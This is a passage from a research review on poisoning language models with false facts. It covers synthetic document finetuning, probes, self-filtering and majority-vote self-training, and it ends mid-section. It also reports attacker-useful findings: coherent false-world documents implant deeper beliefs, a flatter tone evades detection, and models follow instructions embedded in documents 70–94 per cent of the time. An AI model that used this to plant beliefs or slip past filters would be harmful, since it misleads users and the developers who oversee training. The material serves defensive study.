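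Training on one set of capitals and then the other seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer questions about groups, though why is unclear. The collapse does not look like the effect of a false belief that persisted under a corrected answer, because the false capital won on only 25 of 825 boards. The corrected models answered "true" to 50.1 per cent of the questions where that was right and to 49.0 per cent of those where it was wrong, so their answers carried almost no information. Even when both capitals were in the same group, so either one led to the same answer, accuracy was 39.1 per cent, against 86.1 per cent for corrected clean models.

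In a second experiment, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones. This is closer to what an attacker on the web could achieve, since the correct pages would still be there. Correction brought the preference for true capitals to 98.8 per cent, and accuracy in the game fell from 88.8 to 82.7 per cent. The poisoned models were sometimes better and sometimes worse than the clean ones, so there was no consistent loss from the poison.

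Even after correction, however, the poisoned models favored the true capital less strongly than the clean ones did. Its lead was about 5 nats per token in the corrected poisoned models and 13 to 17 in the corrected clean ones. When instructed to use the false capital, the poisoned models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72. A smaller lead might make the fact easier to overturn again, but Tian and Rizoiu did not poison the models a second time. They found that corrected facts in one Llama and one Gemma model stayed corrected through another 512,000 tokens of unrelated text.

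The collapse in decisions may be specific to one setup. Tian and Rizoiu planned the replacement experiment for nine combinations of model and fact type, but in six of them the clean models played the game too poorly from the start. In two of the other three, the clean models lost too much of their skill during later training. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B with capitals gave a usable comparison, in three runs. Training on true statements could also damage a model. In another experiment, a Llama model trained on true capitals answered all 12 factual questions correctly but responded to all 768 decision prompts by repeating a passage from its training text.

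Another possible repair is *unlearning*, which trains a model to assign lower probability to known poisoned examples. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026), unlearning removed about 85 per cent of the planted behaviour from models that summarise text. The method requires finding the poisoned examples first. Tian and Rizoiu did not compare it with truthful correction.

### The bushfire posts

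The experiments on capitals tested simple facts and used very large doses of false statements, which made up about 35 per cent of the training tokens for the two smallest models at the higher dose. Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation at a lower dose.

On 6 January 2020, during Australia's bushfires, the New South Wales police announced that they had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences since early November. CNN (2020) reported that police had charged 24 people with deliberately lighting fires. Others had ignored a total fire ban or dropped a lit cigarette or match. Social media users turned this into a story that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. AAP's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* also found the claim in a tweet by Donald Trump Jr.

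Tian and Rizoiu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 passages from Facebook posts containing this claim. The passages made up 1.76 per cent of the 256,000 training tokens. They trained control models on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, using 12 prompts for each of three training runs.

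In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on false posts wrote that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, and 13 of the 15 false claims came in answers to those ten. The number of false claims varied a lot across the three runs, at 5, 2 and 8. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number of people arrested as 183, while others gave 13 or 133.

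The team separately varied the number (24 or 183) and the wording (charges over alleged arson, or arrests for arson) to find out which part of the posts taught the claim. When the posts used the arrest wording, 58.3 per cent of answers made false claims of arrests if the posts gave the correct number, 24, and 66.7 per cent did if they gave the inflated one. The charges wording produced no such claims with either number. These percentages are rough because each combination had only 12 answers, but the effect of the wording appeared in every run.

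Models trained on the false posts repeated the false figure of 183 charges less often as training went on, in 22 of 48 replies at an early checkpoint and 3 of 48 at the end. Tian and Rizoiu applied a rule to each reply that checked whether the reported number of charges exceeded 50, and then 100. The correct answer was no both times. Of the 22 replies that had given 183, 15 changed to 133, which is still above both thresholds, so their outcomes remained wrong. Across all replies, wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 of 96. The false posts explain only part of this, since neutral training ended with 68 wrong outcomes and corrected training with 48. No final model reported the correct figure of 24.

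### Checking one answer per fact

A developer might protect a self-training loop by asking the model one question about each important fact and checking for the right answer. In the bushfire case, a search for "183" would have let through eight of the 15 false accounts. Checking for the correct number could be even worse, because a model trained on the arrest wording can give that number and still wrongly report that police arrested 24 people for arson. The filter would have to check how each account connects the people to the offence, which is harder to automate than matching a number.

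Comparing the probabilities of two prepared answers can also miss false statements that the model writes when it answers freely. When Tian and Rizoiu let a poisoned Llama model answer freely, it asserted the false capital 17 times, but in ten of those cases it scored the true capital higher as a prepared answer. They found no case of the reverse. The pretraining experiments on brand preferences and false comparisons relied on such scores, so they may have undercounted how often their models would state the planted claims.

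A model can give correct short answers but still use a planted false fact when it writes out its reasoning, as self-training methods often require. Tian and Rizoiu asked poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter models about the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the models gave only the answer, 1 of 231 responses matched the false capital. When they had to name the capital first, 63 did. One model correctly gave Chile's currency as the peso when it gave only the answer, but when it had to name the capital first, it named Berlin and then gave the euro. A model can recall a country's currency without using its capital, so a correct short answer is weak evidence that the planted fact is gone.

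Broad benchmarks are even less likely to reveal a single false fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on documents that put the spleen on the wrong side of the body, then tested it on MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Its score fell from 77.4 to 69.3 per cent, but the matched truthful model fell to 69.6, so nearly all of the loss came from the training itself. The poisoned model preferred the false location in all 12 direct tests, yet it correctly answered the only two MMLU questions that are explicitly about where the spleen is.

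## Whether a model can find the falsehood it was trained on

A correct short answer can hide a planted claim, so a developer might ask the model itself to look for errors. This works only if the model can recognise the claim as false, and poisoning may have damaged the knowledge it needs to do so. In the closest evidence, Slocum and colleagues planted false facts in finished models and then tried several ways of getting the models to notice them. They didn't have a model filter a corpus or retrain on its own output, so their results cover only how a model judges a claim it has already learned.

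### How synthetic document finetuning works

*Synthetic document finetuning* implants a claim by training a model on many generated documents written as if the claim were true. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, comes up with specific documents of each type, and writes and revises them. Slocum and colleagues usually generated 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, for roughly $80.

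The researchers mixed the synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to predict the text. Each synthetic document began with a short tag that the model wasn't trained to predict. Without the tag and the web text, models tended to bring up the planted claim when answering unrelated questions.

In the main experiments, each model received one of 24 claims. The claims fell into four classes, defined partly by the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends.

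| Class | Number of claims | Example | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
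| After the cutoff | 5 | The Assad regime crushed an uprising in December 2024 | Nothing in the training data |

The last class is the least informative, because the original model often already favoured the false version. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, so a version in which nothing happened sounded more likely. In their appendix, the descriptions of some supposedly false claims, such as the one about the June 2025 attack on Minnesota lawmakers, closely match the real events, so it is unclear what the models learned.

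Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. They plotted most results as bars without printed values, so the comparisons below mostly cover the direction and rough size of effects.

Slocum and colleagues use *belief depth* to mean how closely a planted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They test whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements. Models trained on synthetic documents generally used the planted claims in related tasks, except when the claims were egregious. A model that had learned to bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F could carry the error into an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.

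Training on synthetic documents doesn't always change how a model behaves. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on direct questions but not its behaviour in downstream tasks. These are contested social issues, and training on them may work differently from training on a factual claim such as a baking temperature.

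Finetuning a finished model only approximates pretraining. Half of the documents concerned a single claim, and they came after post-training, so no later stage could weaken what they taught. The 20 million tokens per claim were also about 20 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used for each comparison in their pretraining experiment. Smaller amounts also worked, however, and models typically began to favour the false account after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. These experiments therefore show how a model treats a claim it has learned thoroughly, but not whether poisoned web text would teach a claim that thoroughly.

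### Warning the model

In the simplest test, the researchers warned the model before asking about the claim that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The warning lowered the rate of false answers only slightly in models trained on synthetic documents, but much more in models that had only received the claim in a prompt.

In the real Kansas vote, about 59 per cent of voters rejected the amendment. After the warning, the trained model still wrote that the amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48, "according to verified information".

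The researchers also asked models, without mentioning the subject, to name the false information they had recently learned. Models trained with the tag and the web text could almost never do this. Some models trained without them could, but they mentioned the planted claim about as often when the researchers described the new information as true. Training had made the subject so prominent that the models brought it up in either case.

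Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs worked better, and the model often stated the planted claim in response. This is probably because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. An attacker might avoid this detection by writing in a flatter tone.

### Criticising a text

A self-filtering loop might show the model a text and ask what is wrong with it. Slocum and colleagues tested this with answers that stated the planted claim. They told the model that a different model with some false beliefs had written the answer, then asked the model being tested to identify the falsehood and answer the original question again.

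Models caught many egregious claims this way but usually missed the more plausible ones. The Kansas model raised a muddled objection about a six-week abortion ban mentioned in the text and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

This prompt helped the model a lot by revealing that there was an error to find. The same hint might make a filter reject many good documents, since most of a corpus may be fine, but a filter without it would probably catch fewer planted claims. In some cases, models also found errors more readily when told that another model had written the text than when told that they had written it themselves. So a developer whose model reviews its own output may do better not to tell it where the text came from.

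The model with the false gravity law shows how much the type of filter can matter. It used the inverse cube law when solving physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If the distance between two bodies doubles, the force between them falls to a quarter under the real law and an eighth under the planted one. A majority vote could keep answers of an eighth, while a critique step might reject them. Similarly, Tian and Rizoiu's small model named false capitals but rejected them when they were presented as statements.

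The researchers also gave models the full true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely. The models again seldom chose the egregious falsehoods. But this test requires someone to supply the true account, which a model filtering its own data would not have.

### Debating and thinking longer

In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the planted claim over four turns. Most models trained on synthetic documents held on to the claim, and they often tried to persuade Claude with details from the planted story. Models that had only received the claim in a prompt gave it up much more often.

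The published Kansas debate was a fairly weak challenge to the planted belief. The opponent asked how such a narrow victory could have had such immediate legal effects, but in the printed exchange it never said that the amendment had failed. Forty thousand documents had given the model a fairly coherent story, so it could easily reply to an attack on the story's coherence. Pointing out conflicts with other facts didn't work well either, because the models found vague ways to reconcile those facts with their false beliefs.

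Showing the model a detailed true account as if a web search had returned it substantially reduced the false answers. But when the search returned the false account instead, the original model moved towards the falsehood to a similar degree on most types of claim, so the improvement was not because the model could tell good evidence from bad.

More time to reason might help a model find the falsehood. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims, two from each class except the last, in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used four methods to lengthen the reasoning, such as asking for up to 30 steps or forcing the model to use an exact number of tokens. In every case they told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and consistent with other facts.

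None of the methods consistently reduced belief in the planted claims at any reasoning length up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated itself. The model switched between the true and false answers partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases. It usually switched to the true answer when the planted claim was egregious, but to the false one when the claim was more plausible. Extra reasoning could therefore make a filter slightly worse on the more plausible claims, which are the hardest to catch.

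A model could reason about an egregious false claim and still believe it. In an example from Slocum and colleagues' summary, the model used nearly 1,000 tokens and still recommended baking cakes at 450°F, although its reasoning acknowledged that 350°F was common advice.

Across several families of models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models favoured the planted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that existing training methods may not reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs. Later models might learn to do so, but these results give no reason to expect it from size alone.

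### Rating the planted documents

An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closest to a model rating its own corpus. Slocum and colleagues gave models a sample of 40 synthetic training documents and asked how machine-generated they looked, on a scale from 1 (human) to 10 (synthetic). They tested planted claims on six topics, with ordinary web text for comparison.

The original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents with an explicit warning. After training, the models rated documents about their own planted claim as more realistic than the original model had. The trained models rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than real web text for the two claims about events before the cutoff, the Kansas vote and a supposedly unanimous vote by a US Food and Drug Administration committee in favour of the drug Relyvrio.

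Self-filtering can raise factual accuracy when there is no poison, but a shift like this could make it favour planted text. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages on a subject contain the planted claim, and a filter keeps the better-rated half. If it rates planted and other pages alike, about 50 planted pages remain and make up 10 per cent of the pages kept, the same share as before. If it puts every planted page in the top half, all 100 remain and make up 20 per cent. The original model might have removed most of them. A developer would therefore do better to rate the pages with a model that has never trained on them, which is difficult when the same pages appear in successive web crawls.

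The experiment doesn't show that this would happen in a real loop, since nobody used the ratings to select data. The models rated whether a text looked machine-generated, whereas a developer would more likely ask whether it was accurate or useful. The critique test suggests that asking about accuracy would also fail on plausible false claims, but the two ratings might not change by the same amount.

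It is also unclear why the ratings changed. The models had trained on documents of this kind and may have rated them as realistic because the style was familiar, regardless of whether they had learned the claim. A model trained on the same number of synthetic documents about a true fact would have helped to separate the effect of familiarity from that of learning the claim. If familiarity is the cause, honest pages from an earlier corpus would get the same boost as planted ones, and the filter might not raise the planted share at all.

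The revision step was supposed to remove obvious signs of generated text, such as placeholders for names. Models trained on the documents rated the revised versions as slightly more realistic, but Claude 4 Sonnet, which hadn't trained on them, rated the revised versions as more synthetic. The trained models' ratings alone would have suggested that the revision had worked.

### Recognising a false document and learning from it anyway

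Slocum and colleagues also began every training document with a notice saying that the document was synthetic and was meant to make models believe something false. When asked whether such documents were trustworthy, models easily identified them as false. Training on the labelled documents still planted the more plausible claims about as well as training on unlabelled ones. The notice weakened belief only in the egregious claims, and a longer notice that pointed out the specific false statements had much the same effect.

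The ability to spot a false document therefore protects a model only if someone has the model check the document before training and removes it. The one version that prevented learning in every class used chats in which an instruction called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. An attacker has no reason to include an instruction that calls the facts false.

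### What probes and other readouts show

A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to predict whether a statement is true. If the model still represented a planted claim as false, a probe might detect that even when the model answered as if the claim were true.

Slocum and colleagues first trained probes on 200 ordinary true and false statements. Outside the egregious class, these probes mostly classified the planted claim as true and the correct fact as false. The probes did the same for models that had only received the claim in a prompt, even though those models gave it up under pressure. Such a probe result is therefore weak evidence that a claim will last.

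A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts planted in it. The researchers also used 20 facts they had not planted, and tested each of the 60 topics with a probe trained on the other 59. The probe detected most of the false facts but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

A developer who didn't know what an attacker had planted could build a similar probe by planting their own false facts in a copy of the model. But it would miss some of the plausible claims that a critique also misses. Some of what the original probe detected may also have been style, because it partly relied on features related to how normal or surprising something was.

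In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a different readout, a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations in a model's middle layers into words. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. In Qwen3-8B models trained on synthetic documents about one false fact, these words appeared when the model processed other false facts but not when it processed the one it was trained on. This suggests that models with different planted claims might catch each other's errors, although the experiment did not test them as filters.

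But the damage may extend beyond the planted fact. Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real, and compared the probabilities the models gave. The fictional things included famous examples, such as Hogwarts, and newly invented names. Models trained on one false fact lost much of their ability to separate real things from fictional ones.

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes a similar loss in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A probe estimated the probability that each of 40 simple statements was true. The table shows the average estimate for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

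| Training data | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False baking instructions | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| False discovery of a dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Claim that mathematics varies by place | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogue | not tested | 0.88 |
| Ordinary assistant chats | not tested | 0.89 |
| Mathematics problems | not tested | 0.75 |

The post attributes the smaller gaps to false facts, but notes that a change of subject can have a similar effect. In the 8B model, mathematics problems reduced the gap by 0.13, almost as much as the average of 0.15 for false facts. None of the controls used synthetic documents about a true fact, so unfamiliar text might explain much of the change.

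A filter that used these probe scores would also make different mistakes with each model. In the 8B model, the main change was that true statements scored lower, so a strict filter would throw away more good data. In the 3B model, false statements scored higher, so more of them might get through.

### How framing changes what survives

How a false fact is presented can affect whether the model keeps a representation of the true one. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowingly Wrong* with 12 recent news events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome. They generated two sets of questions and answers for each event, both asserting the same false outcome.

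For the first set, they instructed the model that wrote the answers to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the second, they described to the model a world in which the outcome had happened, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew this was true. They removed these instructions before training, so the trained models were trained only on the questions and answers.

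After training, they used a probe to measure how far the true outcome was still ahead:

$$m = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average truth score the probe gives to statements of an outcome, and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the standard deviation of its scores on unrelated prompts. A positive result means that the model still represents the true outcome as more true. Most models trained on the coherent story scored below zero, so they represented the false outcome as more true. Models trained by direct instruction kept more of the old belief, although both groups stated the false outcome in their answers.

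An attacker would therefore do better to write about a consistent false world than to repeat a bare assertion. Similarly, Slocum and colleagues found that revising their documents to be more consistent with the planted story, and to support it more directly, strengthened belief much more than making them look realistic.

Models that kept more of the true belief were also more likely to give harmful or concerning answers to unrelated questions. Among the models trained on the first set, the correlation was 0.96 on one group of test questions and 0.77 on another. Unexpected bad behaviour might therefore alert a developer to a false fact that the model has learned to state but doesn't represent as true. Training on the coherent story produced less of this behaviour for 11 of the 12 facts, so the warning would be weaker for deeper planted beliefs.

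Filters that look for harmful content flagged very little of the false-fact data with either framing. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o, asked to score harm, flagged at most 1.2 per cent. Both flagged at least 76 per cent of datasets containing overtly bad medical or financial advice.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained models on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. When answering freely, these models gave wrong answers like those in their training data, but in multiple-choice tests they still assigned the correct answers a higher probability. A loop that filtered by vote might therefore keep the wrong answers, while one that compared the options directly could reject them. Comparing options would be much less useful against falsehoods planted with synthetic documents, because in Slocum and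 colleagues' experiments, planted claims did about as well in a choice between the true and false answers as in open-ended questions.

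## Models that write and select their own factual training data

Self-filtering can work well on a model that nobody has poisoned. Models make many of their factual errors because they know little about a subject, and their activations often differ between these errors and the facts they know. The best evidence comes from *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), in which models became more accurate after training on their own filtered text than after training on Wikipedia text. The experiment covers one round of writing, selecting and training, with no planted claims.

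### Wikipedia text against the model's own text

The researchers finetuned three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each to write about people, the plots of books and films, and medical terms. For each subject, they used the Wikipedia text and ten passages that the model had written. A program split every passage into short claims, such as "His mother remarried", and a filter selected which claims to keep.

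The external filter was MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, which kept a claim if the Wikipedia text supported it. The internal filter was a probe that read the model's activations at a middle layer and predicted whether a claim had support. A random filter served as a control. Another language model then joined the remaining claims into a paragraph. If no claims remained, the training target was a refusal to answer. The researchers kept the same number of claims per passage in every condition, because shorter texts tend to contain fewer errors.

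They tested the finetuned models on new subjects. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported.

| Subject | Model | No finetuning | Wikipedia text | Wikipedia text, probe | Own text, random | Own text, MiniCheck | Own text, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Mistral | 29.6 | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.4 | 69.5 | 76.6 |
| People | Gemma | 25.5 | 36.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 | 57.8 | 62.1 |
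| People | Llama 2 | 31.6 | 32.9 | none left | 42.2 | 60.5 | 65.9 |
| Plots | Mistral | 13.6 | 34.4 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| Plots | Gemma | 28.7 | 21.4 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Plots | Llama 2 | 47.4 | 25.8 | 37.3 | 50.5 | 59.1 | 59.2 |
| Medical | Mistral | 34.6 | 56.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 | 60.9 | 68.8 |
| Medical | Gemma | 43.6 | 44.1 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| Medical | Llama 2 | 33.2 | 48.9 | 54.7 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 65.1 |

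The model's own text, filtered by the probe, gave the best result in all nine rows. It beat unfiltered Wikipedia text by 12 to 36.5 percentage points and MiniCheck's selection by up to 7.9 points, even though 14 to 37 per cent of the claims that passed the probe had no support in Wikipedia. Some of those claims were probably true, since Wikipedia is incomplete and MiniCheck's labels matched human labels on only 83 per cent of claims in a separate test. MiniCheck also graded the final answers, which should, if anything, have favoured its own selection.

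### What the improvement cost

The finetuned models wrote much less. Mistral's biographies fell from 63 claims to about 10, and its refusal rate rose from 1 per cent to 29 per cent. One of its biographies read, in full, "Gregor Wentzel was born and is known for his work." Two people gave the detail in 100 of these biographies an average rating of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 2.

A good part of the improvement comes from writing less. For Mistral's biographies, the random filter produced about half of the gain. The probe also tended to keep vaguer claims than MiniCheck did, and vague claims are harder to get wrong. The trivia questions in TriviaQA have short answers that leave little room to be vague, and on these MiniCheck did slightly better than the probe (72.9 against 71.0 per cent for Mistral, and 65.8 against 64.8 for Llama). Training on the verified answers was still the worst option by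 far, at 44.2 per cent for Mistral and 39.8 for Llama.

The probe also relies on more than the model's own judgement, because the researchers trained it on labels that MiniCheck had produced from Wikipedia for 151 to 250 subjects in each domain. This took far less checking than verifying thousands of training passages would, but the filter still learned from an outside reference which activations go with supported claims. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a method closer to pure self-filtering, in which a model reports how confident it is in each claim and the low-confidence claims are deleted before training.

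### Why verified text can make a model less accurate

A common explanation is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. If a model has learned nothing about a minor geologist, an example that gives his birthplace rewards it for producing a specific answer that it has not learned. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's wrong answers tend to resemble the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) showed that training on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even when it has stored the right one.

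More recent work suggests that guessing is only part of the problem. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known peaked at 93 per cent, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts, but it didn't fall when the researchers left those facts out.

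Kaplan and colleagues then trained models on invented facts. Facts about invented names that resembled real ones caused a lot of forgetting, but facts about random strings of characters caused almost none, even with a million of them. If the model had merely learned to guess, both should have caused similar forgetting. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

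Interference has other remedies, which weakens the case for self-written data a little. When Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for drifting from an earlier version's outputs, the loss shrank to about 2 points and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. A developer might be able to train on verified text without much harm, although nobody has compared this method with the probe on long answers.

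Neither explanation depends on whether the familiar claims are true. If a model already believes copper melts at 1,185 °C, training on that figure neither requires it to guess nor conflicts with what it has stored. By these measures, the planted claim is better training data than the correct one, which is unfamiliar to the model.

### Scattered errors and planted errors

The errors in the factuality experiment probably came mostly from gaps in knowledge. When a model guesses the geologist's birthplace, its answers vary, and the probe can learn what its activations look like when it guesses. With a planted belief, the model gives the same answer every time, perhaps with activations much like those for a fact it knows. The probe's training labels would help only if they taught it to recognise this kind of error, and labels from a few hundred unrelated subjects may include hardly any examples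 of it.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much harder errors are to detect when a model repeats them. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 samples and under greedy decoding. They scored each detector by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

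Farquhar and colleagues' method, which measures how much the meaning varies between samples, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on errors that repeated. Probes dropped from 0.86–0.96 on varying errors to 0.75–0.86 on repeated ones, even when Tan and colleagues had trained them on errors of the same type from the same dataset. So a probe can catch many repeated errors that a vote across samples would miss. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but their repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common.

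Tan and colleagues studied errors that arose naturally, and planted ones may be harder for a probe to detect. In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model put the probability that mathematics varies by place at 0.40 before the model trained on that claim and 0.94 afterwards. For the false baking instructions, the probability rose from 0.09 to 0.47. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep the mathematics claim and narrowly reject the baking instructions.

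Using a different model to select the data could help. Of the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues found in one Qwen model, only 9.6 per cent were also repeated errors in a larger Llama model. However, two models trained on the same poisoned pages could share more errors.

### Correct answers with false facts in the reasoning

Self-training can also make a scattered error more stable. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to train six models on factual questions. A model earned a reward when its final answer matched an answer key, which is a stricter check than the majority-vote rewards some developers use. But the key did not cover the models' reasoning, where 27 to 55 per cent of sentences contained a false fact.

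Atmakuru and Goyal turned these false facts into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the model picked the false option. After training rewarded an answer whose reasoning contained the false fact, the model picked the false option 4.83 percentage points more often on average. For false facts from questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. On trivia questions, the increase was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the false fact later in the same reasoning. The effect lasted through a second pass over the training data.

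The 5-point increase is modest, and picking an option in a test is different from stating it unprompted. Still, the model became more likely to repeat an error it had made once, and later filters struggle to catch repeated errors. Training could reinforce a planted belief in the same way. Asked whether a furnace at 1,000 °C can melt copper, a model that believes copper melts at 1,185 °C will correctly say no, and a filter that checks only that answer against a key will keep the response, including the false figure. The factuality experiment avoided part of this problem by filtering individual claims instead of whole answers.

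### Repeated self-training without a check on facts

Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested self-training with much less selection. They had OLMo-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters each generate a billion tokens of text, then continued pretraining each model on its own text. They did this three times, using the updated model to generate the text for the next round. The models started writing from an empty prompt or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage sampled from the original corpus.

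Both models got slightly worse, whatever the prompt length. Over three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the smaller model dropped from 29.0 to 26.0 with empty prompts. The training procedure doesn't seem to be the cause, because training on a billion tokens from a curated corpus raised the smaller model's average to 60.6 and left the larger one's unchanged.

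They also tried filtering by perplexity, for one round with the smaller model and empty prompts. The model generated three times as much text, and they kept either the third with the lowest perplexity under that model, the middle third or the third with the highest.

| Training text | Benchmark average | Perplexity on the original corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.9 | 11.04 |
| Own text, unfiltered | 59.5 | 11.34 |
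| Most predictable third | 59.8 | 11.43 |
| Middle third | 59.9 | 11.37 |
| Least predictable third | 59.5 | 11.40 |

Keeping the middle third prevented the drop in benchmark scores, but no filter made the model better than it was at the start, and all of them made it worse at predicting its original corpus. These differences are small, and the paper does not report how much results varied between runs.

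Nakamura and colleagues suggest that when self-training improves a model, the improvement comes from the outside intelligence people add by designing the pipeline. They didn't test such a pipeline, but the factuality experiment fits their explanation, since its probe was trained on Wikipedia. Perplexity is only loosely connected to truth. A model with a planted belief would assign the false figure a higher probability than the true one, so keeping the text with the lowest perplexity might well favour the planted claim.

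### Training data written from untrusted documents

In another form of self-training, a model reads a document, writes questions about it and answers them from the text, and the questions and answers become training data. This lets a model learn from new documents, but it also gives whoever wrote the documents some influence over the training data. In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) examined the data that six models from three families produced this way. They did not measure what a model learns from distorted data.

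The models generated questions disproportionately about passages that stood out, including leftover web markup with no useful content. When the researchers scattered such markup through three document collections, 53 to 85 per cent of the questions on average were about it. Assigning each question to a particular sentence reduced this share to 17 to 53 per cent. These results suggest that an attacker could make a planted claim more likely to appear in the generated data just by changing how it is presented.

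More seriously, when a document contained text that read like an instruction, the model often followed it instead of treating it as part of the document. Averaged over 17 types of instruction, the compliance rate ranged from 70.5 per cent for the smallest model to 94.2 per cent for the most compliant, with a mean of 87.7 per cent. When the embedded text conflicted with the task, the larger Qwen models followed it more often than the smallest one did.

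Cleaning the documents first greatly reduced compliance, and the simplest method worked best. A filter that searched for typical keywords and patterns cut mean compliance to 12.6 per cent and removed almost no legitimate text. A trained classifier cut it to 22.0 per cent but also removed 7 per cent of the legitimate text. Having a language model find and delete the instructions only cut it to 66.3 per cent.

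A keyword filter that looks for instructions would not stop a plain false sentence about copper, and a model told to answer from the document would probably copy the false figure into its training data.

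## Training on the majority answer

The probe in the last section, which made models more accurate, learned from labels based on Wikipedia. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses no labels and instead rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. The name comes from training on the same questions later used to test the model, but the method works on any set of questions.

Experiments on training on the majority answer cover the step from a model's sampled answers to the retrained model. In nearly all of them, the errors arose naturally rather than being planted, mostly because the mathematics was too hard for the model. Before retraining, a model's sampled answers may agree much more often on a planted claim than on these natural errors, which would affect how far the results apply to planted claims.

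### Sample, vote, reward, update

In each step, the model answers a question many times, typically 64, and each answer scores 1 if it matches the majority and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose 40 of 64 answers give copper's melting point as 1,185 °C and 24 give the true 1,085 °C. Answers that match the majority score 1 and the rest score 0, so the average score is 0.625. Each false answer is then 0.375 above the average and each true one is 0.625 below it, so the update moves the model further towards the false answer.

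If all 64 answers say 1,185, every answer gets a reward of 1, which equals the average, so the update for that question is zero. This kind of training therefore strengthens a falsehood when the model sometimes gives other answers, but only preserves one that the model always states.

When the most common answer is usually correct, the method can work very well. Zuo and colleagues found that models trained this way could become more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Their results were close to those from training on the same questions with the true answers.

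### Why more votes do not correct a wrong majority

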